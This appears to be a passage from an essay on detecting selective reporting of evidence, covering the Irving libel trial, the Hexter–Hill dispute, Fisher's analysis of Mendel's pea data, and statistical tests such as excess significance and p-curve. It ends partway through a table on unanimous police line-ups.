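That last difference is less useful than it seems, because an honest inquirer may weigh everything fairly, become convinced and then argue only one side, as Ritter may have done over Iraq. By Haack's standard, such an author falls short in her writing if she suppresses evidence that matters, but a reader would be wrong to call her an advocate, because she didn't fix her conclusion in advance.

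How often this happens depends on how many inquirers are convinced by the time they write. In the invented figures used earlier, 90% of advocates and 30% of inquirers left out all counter-evidence, a ratio of 3. Those figures would result if a third of inquirers were convinced and wrote exactly as advocates do, while the rest always mentioned something on the other side. If two thirds are convinced, 60% of inquirers leave out counter-evidence and the ratio falls to 1.5. If all of them are convinced, the ratio is 1, and a reader can't tell anything from the missing counter-evidence about how an author reached her conclusion. Inquirers are most likely to all be convinced when a question is nearly settled, which is also when one-sided documents are most likely to be right.

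Convinced inquirers are especially prominent in court. Butterflies and Wheels' *Habits* quotes Haack on the scientists lawyers call as expert witnesses. A lawyer who has to make the best possible case for a client has a reason to choose scientists who already accept an answer while others in their field remain undecided. The lawyer has selected the person rather than the facts, and the witness may have reached the view honestly and may testify with complete sincerity. Haack adds that the more often scientists testify, the more "unbudgeably confident" they may become, so a view that was open to revision at the start of a career may be fixed by the end of it.

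A reader can give a one-sided case less weight without deciding which kind of author wrote it. Haack (2013), in *Problems and Projects in the Theory (and Practice) of Evidence Law*, judges evidence by how well it supports the claim, how secure it is independently of the claim, and how much of the relevant evidence it includes. She applies this to a 1945 American case in which a bus injured a Mrs Smith on Main Street. Only one company had a franchise to run a bus line there, so the bus was probably theirs, but the court ruled that this was not enough because private and chartered buses could also use the street. Haack agrees because the evidence left out too much that was relevant, such as whether the company's drivers were on strike that day.

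She also describes the English case of Raymond Easton. Strong DNA evidence linked him to a crime, but his Parkinson's disease was so advanced that he was physically unable to commit it. A single missing fact like this could outweigh all the other evidence, whatever the reason it was missing. Judging whether the evidence is complete requires some idea of what evidence is available, but that idea can be fairly modest. For example, a juror can ask whether chartered buses used Main Street without knowing the answer or forming any opinion of Mrs Smith's lawyers.

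### Judging a claim by its origin

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of judging a belief by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said he discovered the ring structure of benzene in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* explains that the dream is evidence neither for nor against the ring, which chemists had to test. *The Archimedean Urge* points out that every belief has accidental causes, such as a person's birthplace and education, so having such a cause can't be enough to make a belief false or unjustified.

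A reader who discounts an advocate's case commits this fallacy if he reasons that the conclusion is false because an advocate wrote the case. Discovering that an author's conclusion was fixed in advance removes a reason to trust it but gives no reason to believe the opposite. If the advocate's best case is weak, that can be a reason to believe the opposite, but only because it implies that the advocate failed to find stronger evidence.

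The origin of a claim does matter when a reader can't assess the reasons for it directly. In *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves are trusted by people who can't work through the possible continuations themselves but understand how the program searches for them. Origins also matter for a list of selected facts, because its weight depends on how the facts were selected. Asking how they were selected is part of weighing the evidence, not a fallacy.

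Yudkowsky regards the genetic fallacy as a true fallacy because a belief's original cause is not the same as everything now known for and against it. But he adds, in the text at Read the Sequences, that people change their minds less often than they think, so accusations about origins carry some force. Someone who took a belief from a source they no longer trust may never have reconsidered it. Discovering where it came from is then a good reason to re-examine the current evidence, though the belief may survive.

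Yudkowsky also warned readers not to treat the parable as a "Fully General Counterargument", an objection that people can use against any conclusion they dislike. "My opponent is a clever arguer" is such an objection, and the person raising it may be determined to keep the views he started with. Yudkowsky writes that the cleverest arguer in the world may point out that the sun is shining, and it is still probably daytime. A juror who dismisses the prosecutor because she is paid to convict has an objection that works equally well against the ten witnesses and the school fight, although the ten witnesses should leave him nearly certain of Bob's guilt and the school fight should make him doubt it.

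## Historical advocacy and errors that all point one way

Unlike the juror in the murder trial, who could question the ten witnesses himself, readers of history can rarely check the evidence, because few of them will visit an archive to compare a footnote with the document it cites. A historian who wants a particular conclusion can therefore misreport documents as well as choose among them. Some historians think such misreporting leaves a recognisable pattern, a *convergence of errors*, in which an author's mistakes all favour the same conclusion. Mistakes made through carelessness should sometimes favour the other side.

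An English court examined this idea in 2000. The American historian Deborah Lipstadt had written in *Denying the Holocaust* that the British author David Irving bent historical evidence to fit his ideology, particularly to exonerate Hitler. Irving sued her and her publisher, Penguin Books, for libel. English law presumes that defamatory words are untrue, so the defendants had to prove that the charge was substantially true, which meant showing that Irving had misrepresented the evidence and had done so deliberately.

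Mr Justice Gray stressed in *Trial Judgement* that his task was to assess how Irving had treated the available evidence, and that it was for historians to decide what had happened under the Nazis. He applied the ordinary civil standard, under which a claim must be more likely true than not. But he accepted that the more serious an allegation is, the less likely it is to be true and the stronger the evidence for it must be. In effect, he began by assuming that few historians falsify their sources.

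### Two years with the footnotes

The defence hired the historian Richard Evans to go through Irving's work. In *Denial*, Evans recalls that he and two research students began in 1997 and that he completed a 740-page report in July 1999. The defence paid all three. He says none of them had read Irving's books before or knew what they would find.

The team chose 19 events or groups of events that Irving himself had put forward as the only reliable evidence of Hitler's attitude to the Holocaust. Irving claimed that every one showed Hitler to be "probably the best friend the Jews had in the Third Reich". The team divided up the events and met every couple of weeks to discuss their findings. As a control, they also examined Irving's accounts of the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945 to see whether he falsified evidence on other subjects.

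They had far more than the published books. The court ordered Irving to hand over recordings of his speeches, his correspondence with publishers, his research notes and much else. At the trial, Irving represented himself and cross-examined Evans for 28 hours.

### Why the judge ruled out honest mistakes

Gray first decided which criticisms were sound. He upheld most of those the defence made under its nineteen headings. He rejected others, for example the complaint that Irving had twisted a speech Hitler gave in May 1944, because Irving had quoted the relevant part in full and readers could judge it for themselves. He then asked whether the errors he had found were deliberate.

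Gray's first reason for thinking so was that the vast majority of Irving's errors made Hitler look better or moved the blame to someone else. He wrote that historians are human and that they misread documents and overlook evidence, but he had seen no error of Irving's that made Hitler look worse.

Two of the errors concern notes that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, wrote in 1941. On 30 November, Himmler recorded an instruction not to liquidate one transport of Jews from Berlin. Irving presented this as proof that Hitler had forbidden the killing of Jews in general, although nothing in the evidence showed that the instruction came from Hitler. In the note for 1 December, Irving misread the German word *haben* ("have") as *Juden* ("Jews"), which turned the note into an order that Jews were to stay where they were, in safety.

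Gray allowed that misreading one word might look like a simple mistake. His second reason was that other errors were too gross to be explained that way. The Dresden death toll is an example. According to Evans, a police report put the dead at 25,000, and Joseph Goebbels's propaganda ministry added a zero to make it 250,000. Irving called the inflated document spurious in 1963, before he had seen a copy. He obtained one in 1964 and soon assured the Provost of Coventry Cathedral that he had no doubt it was authentic. The copy's owner then told Irving that he could not vouch for it. Irving still printed it, without reservations, in an appendix to the 1966 edition of his book. When official reports confirmed the lower figure, he wrote to *The Times* about it, but in the 1990s he again claimed that 100,000 or more people had died.

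The third reason was that Gray found many of Irving's explanations unconvincing, though he recognised that authors may struggle to remember why they left something out years earlier. For example, at Hitler's 1924 trial, a police officer named Hofmann had testified that Hitler disciplined a follower for raiding a Jewish shop. Irving used the story without telling readers that Hofmann was a loyal Nazi. He told the court that Hofmann's evidence was too long to include, but it ran to only five pages. He also said he could not have known about Hofmann's allegiance. When counsel reminded him that he had claimed to have read all five pages, he said he had not "paid attention" to that part.

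Irving also set stricter tests for inconvenient documents than for useful ones. He treated a note linked to Franz Schlegelberger, an official at the Ministry of Justice, as a "high-level diamond document" showing that Hitler wanted to postpone the whole Jewish question until after the war. The note is an undated, unsigned copy that records what another official claimed Hitler had said. Yet Irving claimed that a 1943 letter stating how many corpses the ovens at Auschwitz could burn each day was forged, although copies exist in two archives. Gray agreed that the letter had some odd features but saw little reason to doubt it. Irving was also highly sceptical of Auschwitz survivors and camp officials but accepted what Hitler's former adjutants told him decades later.

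This fourth test comes closest to revealing an author's selection rule. If an author rejects one document because its origin is uncertain and accepts another whose origin is more uncertain, uncertainty can't be the real reason for the rejection. A reader can sometimes apply the test to a single book, if the author describes the documents and explains why they trusted or rejected them. The other tests usually require an archive or a chance to question the author.

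Gray also considered how Irving responded to evidence during the trial, where the court could observe him directly. Irving had claimed that small groups shot Jews in the East without authority. Under questioning, he accepted that the shootings were systematic and that Hitler had approved them, but he later withdrew part of this concession. Gray thought the withdrawal showed a determination to keep to a preferred version of history "even if the evidence does not support it", which is close to the definition of a fixed conclusion.

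Gray's use of Irving's concessions is less persuasive. He took Irving's readiness to give up major claims as a sign that Irving had been willing to say things he must have known were contrary to the evidence. But someone trying to find the truth would also give up a claim when shown good evidence against it, and on appeal Irving's lawyer cited the concessions as signs of objectivity. They count against Irving mainly because much of the evidence had been available to him for years.

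### How improbable is a one-sided run?

Gray wrote that one would not expect genuine mistakes to be so consistent, but he did not put a number on it. Suppose an author makes 20 errors that affect Hitler's reputation, each equally likely to help or harm it, and that no error makes another more likely. The probability that all 20 point the same way is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{524{,}288}$$

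The 2 is there because the errors could all have harmed Hitler instead. Lipstadt had named the direction before Evans began work, so one could also calculate the probability that all 20 would fall on the side she named, which is about 1 in 1,050,000. A run with one exception would still be striking, since the probability that at least 19 of the 20 errors point the same way is about 1 in 25,000.

The assumption that the errors are independent is doubtful, however. Several of Irving's concern the same few days, such as Kristallnacht, the attacks on Jews and their property across Germany in November 1938, and the aftermath. Errors about different events can be connected too. A historian who honestly but wrongly concluded that Hitler wanted to postpone the Jewish question would tend to read later ambiguous documents in that light, and one mistake could produce several more. If the 20 errors amount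 to only four independent groups, the probability that all of them point the same way is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{4} = \frac{1}{8}$$

An honest author's errors may not be evenly balanced. Irving said he intended to write *Hitler's War* from Hitler's perspective, and he interviewed several of Hitler's former staff. A historian who relied on such people could repeat their errors, most of which would presumably favour Hitler. The table shows how the probability changes if each error, or each group of errors, is more likely to favour him.

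| Chance that each error favours Hitler | All 20 independent errors point the same way | All 4 independent groups point the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0002% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 41% |
| 90% | 12% | 66% |

The figure of one in 524,000 therefore applies only if the historian and his sources have no leaning and each error is independent of the others. Irving's errors were probably not fully independent, but they covered many years and several kinds of document, so four groups may be too few.

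### Prejudice and the critics' own selection

Even the smallest of these probabilities would rule out only accident. Someone who sincerely believed that Hitler had protected the Jews would also misread documents in Hitler's favour, without meaning to deceive anybody. Suppose that errors all point the same way in 95% of cases where the author is lying and 80% where the author is sincerely prejudiced. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.2, so the pattern hardly helps to tell the two apart. The Dresden document is much better evidence of deceit, because Irving vouched for it after expressing doubts about it himself.

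Evans recalls that near the end of the trial the judge alarmed the defence by asking whether Irving was sincere in his Holocaust denial. The defence's barrister maintained that he was. Evans thinks Irving believed it so sincerely that he felt entitled to manipulate the evidence to match.

The libel case depended on intent, but this report's definition of an advocate does not, so a sincerely prejudiced historian can also be an advocate. Errors that favour one conclusion don't prove that it was fixed in advance, since an author whose conclusion was only partly fixed would also make errors that mostly favour it.

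Another objection is that the defence chose which errors to put before the court. If Irving had made 40 errors, 20 favouring Hitler and 20 against him, a hostile critic could have presented only the first 20 and claimed that all the errors pointed one way. The coin reporter did the same thing when she named the heads and left out the tails.

This objection has less force here than it would against an ordinary hostile review. Irving had chosen many of the documents himself as proof of his case, so the critics were checking his preferred evidence. He also knew his own books better than anyone and had a strong motive to find mistakes in them that made Hitler look worse. He gave the court a list of his derogatory remarks about Hitler, but such remarks can be correct. He needed errors that made Hitler look worse, and Gray saw none.

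Dresden is of limited use as a control because Irving had a stake in that subject too. Exaggerating the number of Germans killed by Allied bombs allowed him to compare the raids with the Holocaust. His purely military history is a better comparison. Gray praised its thorough research, and Donald Watt, a diplomatic historian whom Irving called as a witness, was impressed by his scholarship wherever his political convictions weren't involved. If an author is reliable except where he has a stake, incompetence is a poor explanation for his errors.

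To decide whether the errors were deliberate, Gray considered Irving's speeches, diaries and associates as well as his books. He accepted that evidence that Irving was a dispassionate student of the Nazi era would have counted strongly in his favour, but he found that Irving was an antisemite and a racist who mixed with neo-Nazis. He concluded that, for the most part, Irving had falsified the historical record deliberately to suit his ideological beliefs.

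Irving then asked for permission to appeal. In *Appeal*, Lord Justice Pill gives the court's reasons for refusing it in July 2001 and quotes an earlier refusal by Lord Justice Sedley, who called Irving's disposition "the cement between the bricks". Sedley thought that errors which might have been casual misreadings in another historian were persistent misinterpretations in Irving's work, and that they all followed his ideology. If Sedley was right, a reader with only the books and the archives could have shown that Irving misrepresented the evidence, but would have found it harder to prove why.

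### Leaving out the next sentence

Irving argued that a dishonest historian would not have worked as openly as he did. He usually said in a footnote where a document could be found, often quoted the original German, and made his discoveries available to other historians. This openness is some evidence of good faith, but it also allowed critics to catch him. An author who reports documents accurately but leaves out the inconvenient ones gives critics much less to check.

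One of Irving's omissions was easy to prove. In a note to the 1977 edition of *Hitler's War*, he wrote that Hitler's foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, had "exonerated him wholly" in a statement written in his cell at Nuremberg. Irving quoted Ribbentrop as refusing to believe that Hitler ordered the destruction of the Jews. He left out the next sentence, in which Ribbentrop said one had to suppose that Hitler at least knew about it. Gray accepted that historians have to shorten quotations, but held that doing so must not give a distorted impression.

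This case is simple because the sentence Irving left out contradicts the word "wholly". If he had printed the same quotation without comment, every word on the page would have been true. Critics could still have objected to where he ended the quotation, but they would have had to argue about how much the next sentence mattered.

The defence would also have had to show that Irving knew about the evidence he was accused of suppressing. One such item was an account by Schultz-Dubois's widow, which described how Hitler reacted to a protest about the shooting of Jews in Riga. Irving testified that he had not read that passage of the book in which it appeared, and Gray was not persuaded that he knew of it at the time. Gray added that Irving would have been entitled to discount the account anyway, since it was at least third-hand and came from an opponent of Hitler.

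Successive editions of a book can show what its author knew. Pill records that Irving wrote in the 1977 edition of *Hitler's War* that the Nazis had "liquidated" a group of Jews from Rome. The 1991 edition leaves this out but, according to the court, still portrays Hitler's intervention as moderate. A reader needs only the two editions, not an archive or a court order, to see that Irving had the fact and dropped it. Comparing them doesn't show why he dropped it, and he explained another omission by saying that the 1991 edition was an abridgement.

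A critic can check whether omissions, like errors, all point one way. If an author left out 20 relevant facts and all 20 counted against the conclusion, that would be suspicious. But the critic would again be counting only one side unless they worked from a fair list of the available evidence, including any favourable facts the author left out.

### Hexter's charge against Hill

In 1975 two historians argued in public about selection of this kind. Christopher Hill was a Marxist historian of seventeenth-century England. The American historian J. H. Hexter reviewed a collection of Hill's essays in the *Times Literary Supplement* on 24 October and accused him of "source-mining", which means searching texts for passages that support a thesis and ignoring their context. He also called Hill a "lumper", someone who gives very different people a convenient shared identity.

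Hill replied on 7 November. According to Bhoghal and Haydon's summary in *First Responses*, he argued that all historians are source-miners and lumpers to some extent, and that their job is to impose some order on the past. That doesn't answer the charge, because Hexter was objecting specifically to choosing passages because they suited the thesis.

Hexter (1979), in *Reply to Mr. Palmer*, calls Hill's use of quotation "immaculate" when Hill is documenting facts, such as the outrage of people whom the church courts had punished. He thought the problems arose when Hill was supporting one of his major themes, but he was not accusing Hill of falsifying documents.

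He reprinted one of the disputed paragraphs, in which Hill argues that Puritan preachers, by judging actions by their motives, allowed "bourgeois lay society" to impose its own standards. Hill quotes four preachers. One of them, William Perkins, says that a man sins if he seeks more goods than he needs, but Hill points out that Perkins counted as necessary whatever a man required to keep his social position. Hill suspects that congregations paid more attention to the permission than to the qualifications.

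Hill's paragraph contains no evidence from anyone who heard the sermons. Hexter noted that, as far as he and Hill knew, merchants had said nothing on the point. But Hill prints Perkins's warning, which counts against his theme, and the words "one may suspect" show that his claim about the congregations is a guess. Irving, by contrast, called Himmler's note of 30 November "incontrovertible evidence". Hill's reader can accept the quotations and reject the guess, but can't tell whether other sermons would have given a different impression.

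Hexter's evidence was also selective. He had described his method as "sampling", and Palmer notes in *The Burden of Proof* (1979) that Hexter treated Hill's essays as a "representative sample". In his reply, Hexter admitted that his wording was misleading. He had looked at passages where Hill was supporting a major theme, which is where he thought the fault lay. A random check of Hill's citations would have been fairer. Hexter also disliked Marxist interpretations of the period, and by 1979 he was calling them "fool's gold". He cut his remarks about Hill's Marxism when he reprinted the review, and said that his argument had never depended on them. That is reasonable, since a critic's dislike of Marxism doesn't affect whether a quotation is representative.

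According to *The Burden of Proof*, other historians, including G. E. Aylmer and Hugh Trevor-Roper, had criticised an earlier book of Hill's on the same grounds as Hexter did. But Hill had admitted some of the weaknesses of his method in that book's introduction. He also said there that he wanted to provoke a debate, which gave readers a reason to expect a one-sided case.

The dispute never had a clear outcome, as Irving's trial did. *Agent of Influence*, a London Review of Books review of a biography of Hill, calls his reply to Hexter dignified but adds that "mud stuck". The reviewer remembers reading the attack in 1975 and deciding that Hill was guilty, a conclusion he now considers too hasty. The British Academy's obituary memoir *Christopher Hill* (2005) mentions the claim that Marxism led Hill to ignore evidence that did not support it, but does not settle how far the claim was valid.

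It is also unclear how fixed Hill's conclusions were. He published a class-based account of the English Civil War in 1940, and his later comments suggest that its confident materialism embarrassed him. He never quite gave up the idea of a "bourgeois revolution", but the British Academy memoir describes its meaning as changing uneasily over the years. He therefore let the evidence change something in his account, though perhaps not the part his critics cared about.

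Hill's critics had an advantage over Irving's because Hill seldom used manuscripts, so much of the evidence he chose from was in print. A patient reader could go through all of Perkins's published sermons and count the passages that Hill could have quoted against his own argument.

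## Evidence that agrees too well

Suppose a critic went through Perkins's sermons and found 15 passages that Hill could have quoted against himself. Whether that is suspicious depends on how many of them an honest historian would have quoted, and nobody knows. In some other fields, people know roughly how much honestly reported evidence should disagree. Measurements scatter, sound experiments fail through bad luck, and truthful witnesses misremember. An author who leaves out whatever doesn't fit also removes this noise, and a reader who knows how much to expect may notice that it is missing.

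A listener who hears a report of three heads from the coin that lands heads either 2/3 or 1/3 of the time can ask whether the reporter is an inquirer or an advocate. An inquirer who chose three flips in advance will see three heads with probability 8/27 if the coin favours heads and 1/27 if it favours tails, which averages to 1/6 because the two biases are equally likely. An advocate for heads who can pick any three heads out of ten flips will be able to report three heads about 85% of the time.

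$$\frac{P(\text{three heads} \mid \text{advocate})}{P(\text{three heads} \mid \text{inquirer})} \approx \frac{0.849}{0.167} \approx 5.1$$

A listener who began with a 10% suspicion that the reporter was an advocate should now put it at about 36%.

If the coin lands heads either 99% or 1% of the time, the same announcement is almost no evidence that it came from the advocate. The inquirer reports three heads 48.5% of the time and the advocate 50% of the time, a ratio of 1.03, so the suspicion rises only from 10% to 10.3%. The advocate is as determined as before, but flips of this coin disagree so rarely that he has almost nothing to hide.

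A listener who guesses wrongly about the coin will therefore misjudge the reporter. If he assumes the 2/3 coin when it is really the 99% one, he will more than triple his suspicion of an honest reporter nearly half the time. An advocate who expects this scrutiny can also include a tail, but this weakens his case. A trusting listener who hears two heads and a tail gets a ratio of 2 for the heads-biased coin, instead of the 8 he would get from three heads.

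### Fisher and Mendel's peas

The best-known real case concerns Gregor Mendel, the Austrian monk whose experiments on peas founded genetics. Mendel crossed plants from round seeds with plants from wrinkled ones. The first generation of seeds was all round, but about a quarter of the next were wrinkled, close to the ratio of 3 round to 1 wrinkled that his theory predicted. In *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, the statistician Fisher (1936) checked whether the published counts varied around the predicted ratios as much as chance should make them.

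Mendel counted 7,324 seeds in this experiment. The theory predicts 5,493 round and 1,831 wrinkled, and he reported 5,474 and 1,850, a difference of 19 in each count. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 37. To put different experiments on one scale, statisticians square each difference, divide the square by the predicted count and add up the results. The total is called chi-square.

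$$\frac{19^2}{5493} + \frac{19^2}{1831} \approx 0.26$$

When the theory is right and the counts are reported honestly, the value from a comparison like this one averages 1. A single low value means little, because honest experimenters often get one by luck. Fisher added up the values for all the experiments and checked the sum against the expected total, which is the number of independent comparisons.

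| Experiments | Expected chi-square | Mendel's data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 ratios | 7 | 2.14 |
| 2 to 1 ratios | 8 | 5.17 |
| Two traits together | 8 | 2.81 |
| Make-up of egg and pollen cells | 15 | 3.67 |
| Three traits together | 26 | 15.32 |
| Variation between individual plants | 20 | 12.49 |
| Total | 84 | 41.61 |

Although scientists normally worry when chi-square is too high, because that means the theory fits badly, Fisher worried that the total for Mendel's experiments was too low, at about half the expected value. He calculated that honest counts would fit this well or better only about 7 times in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, simulated the experiments a million times and got about 2 in 100,000.

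Luck could bring honest counts close to the true ratio. But Fisher also found counts that were close to a ratio he thought was wrong. Mendel expected that, among plants showing the dominant form of a trait, two would be hybrids for every one that was pure. For traits such as flower colour, he tested each plant by growing ten of its offspring, and he called it pure if all ten showed the dominant form. Each offspring of a hybrid has a 3/4 chance of showing it, so some hybrids will pass as pure:

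$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{10} \approx 0.056$$

Mendel tested 600 plants in this way. With about 5.6% of the hybrids misclassified, he should have counted around 377 hybrids, not the 400 he expected. He reported 399. Fisher calculated that a deviation this favourable to Mendel's expectation would occur by chance once in 29 trials. If Mendel again grew ten offspring per plant, his experiment on three traits had the same fault, and Fisher put the chance of both results together at 1 in 444. These results are better evidence about the selection rule than the overall closeness is, because they suggest that something shifted the counts towards what Mendel expected and away from what the peas produced.

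Fisher suggested that an assistant "who knew too well what was expected" might have deceived Mendel; he did not conclude that Mendel was a fraud. He also considered the natural tendency to give the theory the benefit of the doubt when a seed is deformed or discoloured, but this could not explain the experiments in which Mendel classified whole plants.

Another possibility is that the experimenter became convinced partway through and then grew less careful with awkward plants. The dates of the experiments, as Fisher reconstructed them, roughly match this. Before 1863 the fit was only slightly too good, and honest data would fit that well about once in 13 trials. The 1863 data fitted so well that Fisher thought chance would scarcely match them once in 2,000 trials. However, the early data include only 14 comparisons, too few to show that the counting was fair at first, and Fisher himself thought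 the bias probably affected nearly all the data.

### Seventy years of explanations

Few people took up Fisher's charge until the 1960s. Pires and Branco count at least 50 papers on it between 1964 and 2007. One critic argued that Fisher had misused chi-square, and A. W. F. Edwards, Fisher's last student, refuted him. Others proposed that peas might naturally vary less than the calculation assumes. The review *Mendel* reports that a pea geneticist refuted this idea by testing it against other breeders' counts published since 1927.

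*MENDEL*, an article written for the 150th anniversary of Mendel's lectures, argues that he almost certainly had more data than he published and, as a gifted teacher, sorted them to make the most convincing case. It says he meant to clarify, not to deceive. That may well be true, but the article still concedes that he selected his data.

Pires and Branco calculated how one simple selection rule would affect Mendel's data. The *p-value* here is the probability that chance alone would produce a fit at least as bad as the one observed. If Mendel's theory was right and he reported everything, his p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, but too few of them were low. If he instead repeated every experiment whose p-value was below 0.2 and published only the better run, a published p-value would fall below 0.2 only if both runs did, which happens 4% of the time instead of 20%. The threshold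 that best matched Mendel's figures was 0.201. Under that rule, an overall fit at least as close as his would occur about a third of the time.

So a rather mild habit, with no invented plants, could produce a fit that looks almost impossible. Pires and Branco don't suggest that Mendel calculated p-values, which nobody did in the 1860s. Mendel's own text gives mixed support for this explanation. He repeated an experiment that had come out at 60 to 40 and got 65 to 35, but he published both results. He also mentioned further experiments without giving their figures. Edwards and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld had each concluded that somebody adjusted the counts rather than leaving bad ones out. Pires and Branco reply that their rule reproduces much of the pattern that led Edwards to think so. But their simulations assume that Mendel's ratios are correct, so they don't address his close fit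 to the one that was wrong.

The statistical finding has held up better than any explanation for it. In 2008 five scholars published a book meant to end the controversy, and they dismissed all of Fisher's doubts except this one. *Mendel's pea crosses* notes that Edwards reassessed Fisher's analysis and essentially upheld it.

None of this shows that Mendel's conclusion was fixed. Fisher thought Mendel had worked out the theory first and planned the experiments as a demonstration, but Mendel could still have abandoned the theory if the peas had come out at 5 to 1. The theory was also correct, so a reader in 1866 who rejected it because the data had too little noise would have made a bad mistake.

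### Too many successful experiments

Few sciences predict exact ratios, but a reader can often estimate how many experiments should succeed. The *power* of a study is the probability that it will reach statistical significance if the effect is real and of a given size. It depends mainly on the size of the effect and the number of people or animals tested. In 2007, John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos published a test that adds up the power of each study in a group to get the expected number of significant results, then compares this with the number reported.

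Suppose a paper reports ten experiments, each with 50% power. With honest reporting, about five should succeed, and the chance that all ten do is 1 in 1,024. A researcher who ran more experiments and published only the successes could produce such a paper every time, so ten successes favor selective publication over honest reporting by a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. If each experiment had 95% power, all ten would succeed 60% of the time with honest reporting, and the ratio would be only 1.7, which is weak evidence of selective publication.

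Readers have to estimate power, usually from the published effects, which selective reporting tends to exaggerate. The exaggeration makes the test too lenient, because readers then expect honest experiments to succeed more often than they would. But a reader who underestimates an effect will accuse people whose experiments really did work.

*Do methods matter in the meta-analysis of partial correlation coefficients?* (2026) applied a descendant of the test to 172 meta-analyses, each of which pools many studies of one question. Without selection, 37.4% of the results should have been significant. The actual share was about 4.5 percentage points higher, and dividing this excess by the 62.6% that should have been non-significant gives an estimate of how common selection was:

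$$\frac{0.04455}{1 - 0.3743} \approx 0.071$$

By this estimate, selection turned about 7% of the results that should have been non-significant into significant ones. The estimate doesn't depend on any assumption about how this happened. Researchers may have left non-significant results unpublished, tried several analyses, or submitted everything to editors who accepted only significant results. In the last case, the literature as a whole would look like an advocate's work even if every author were an inquirer.

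The psychologist Gregory Francis applied the excess-success test to individual papers and, from 2012, published critiques of those that failed. Uri Simonsohn objected that these critiques were a selected sample. If someone tests 100 honest papers with a 10% false-alarm rate, about ten will fail, and publishing only those ten would make honest authors look guilty. Francis later tested every article in the journal *Psychological Science* from 2009 to 2012 that reported at least four experiments and gave enough detail. Of these 44 articles, 36 failed, far more than the four or so that a 10% false-alarm rate would explain.

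That answers the objection for the journal, though not for each article in it. Simonsohn also objected that missing results don't show that an effect is unreal, and on this point he seems right. A researcher might run twelve experiments on a real effect and hide the two that failed. The test would detect the hiding, but a reader would still have to work out how much evidence the other ten provide.

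### What survives the selection

Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons proposed a method for this, the *p-curve*, in 2014. They assume that the failures are missing and analyze only the significant results, those with p-values below .05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no effect.

If none of the effects is real and researchers simply left their nonsignificant results unpublished, the published p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and .05, with a fifth below .01 and another fifth between .04 and .05. If the effects are real, most of the p-values will be very small. In studies with 50% power, about 54% of the significant p-values fall below .01 and only 7% between .04 and .05. Many results just under .05 would suggest that researchers had adjusted their analyses until they reached the threshold, which is called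 *p-hacking*.

For example, suppose five studies each report a p-value of .01. Dividing by .05 gives 0.2, the chance that a significant result would be at least this strong if there were no effect. The current version of p-curve converts each 0.2 into a position on the bell curve, −0.84, and combines the five:

$$\frac{5 \times (-0.84)}{\sqrt{5}} \approx -1.88$$

A total this low would occur only 3% of the time if none of the effects were real. In P-curve's terms, these studies have "evidential value", meaning that selective reporting alone is unlikely to explain them.

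Some kinds of selection can make p-curve misleading. Suppose there is no effect and a researcher runs twenty independent tests, publishing the smallest p-value whenever it is significant. About 28% of the published values will then be below .01 and 13% between .04 and .05, which looks like weak evidence of a real effect. Rolf Ulrich and Jeff Miller made this objection in 2015, and the method was revised in reply.

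The result also depends on which studies the analysis includes. Simmons and Simonsohn analysed 34 studies of "power posing", the claim that an expansive posture changes people's hormones and willingness to take risks, and found evidence for it lacking. Amy Cuddy and two colleagues then analysed 55 studies, including the same 34, and found clear evidential value.

Morey and Davis-Stober (2025) argue in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure* that p-curve is unsound. They give an example of three studies whose combined p-value is .048, just low enough for p-curve to find evidential value. Rounding the weakest study's test statistic from 1.964 to 1.96 raises the combined p-value to .198, and p-curve no longer finds evidential value. They also show that strengthening one study can weaken the overall result, because p-curve uses a second cutoff at .025 and a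 p-value just below either cutoff counts heavily against evidential value.

Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, accepts that p-curve can behave in the ways its critics describe but says it rarely does. When he simulated groups of about ten studies and lowered every p-value slightly, the overall result got weaker in at most 2.8% of cases. Adding a study with a p-value of .04988 reduced the method's power by 5% at most, and a study with 35% power would produce a value that close to .05 only about once in 2,500 attempts. His software also shows users what happens when they remove the most extreme results.

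These simulations fairly answer the complaint about rare cases, but not Morey and Davis-Stober's objection about what a positive result means. Strictly, a positive result rejects only the hypothesis that *every* effect is zero, so one sound study among fifty worthless ones could justify it. Researchers often treat it as a judgment on a whole literature. Morey and Davis-Stober found that, in 186 papers citing the 2015 version, about 84% of the p-curves were positive and 4.4% pointed to a lack of evidential value.

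The two sides also disagree about p-curve's estimates of average power. In one example with widely varying studies, Morey and Davis-Stober calculate that the true average is 66% and that p-curve would give 87%, no matter how many studies were included. Simonsohn attributes such errors to a few studies with extremely high power, and cites simulations of varied studies in which the estimate was off by only about 1%. In a real example from Replication Index's *Is z-curve just another p-curve* (2026), p-curve predicted that 91% of the replications in a large psychology project would succeed, but only 36% did. The blog promotes a rival method called z-curve, so its choice of example is not neutral, but the gap is very large.

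As of 2026, researchers still use tests for excess significance, while p-curve's critics and inventors disagree about whether anyone should use it. Morey and Davis-Stober advise against almost all of p-curve's tests, and against the remaining one until statisticians understand it better. Lakens (2025), in *Why we should stop using statistical techniques*, quotes Morey's complaint that the p-curve papers appeared in psychology journals with very little statistical detail. Other work, such as *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026), tries to estimate how large publication bias is instead of only detecting it, which is probably more useful in fields where everyone already assumes that some failures are missing.

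### Why a unanimous line-up can prove less

The statistical tests so far check whether an author, or a whole literature, has removed disagreement. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, examine how agreement affects the conclusion itself. Their main example is a police line-up. Using earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assume a small chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because only the suspect resembles the description. In a biased line-up, every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

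The table gives the probability of guilt when every witness picks the suspect, calculated from these figures and starting from 50%.

| Witnesses, all in agreement | No line-ups biased | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
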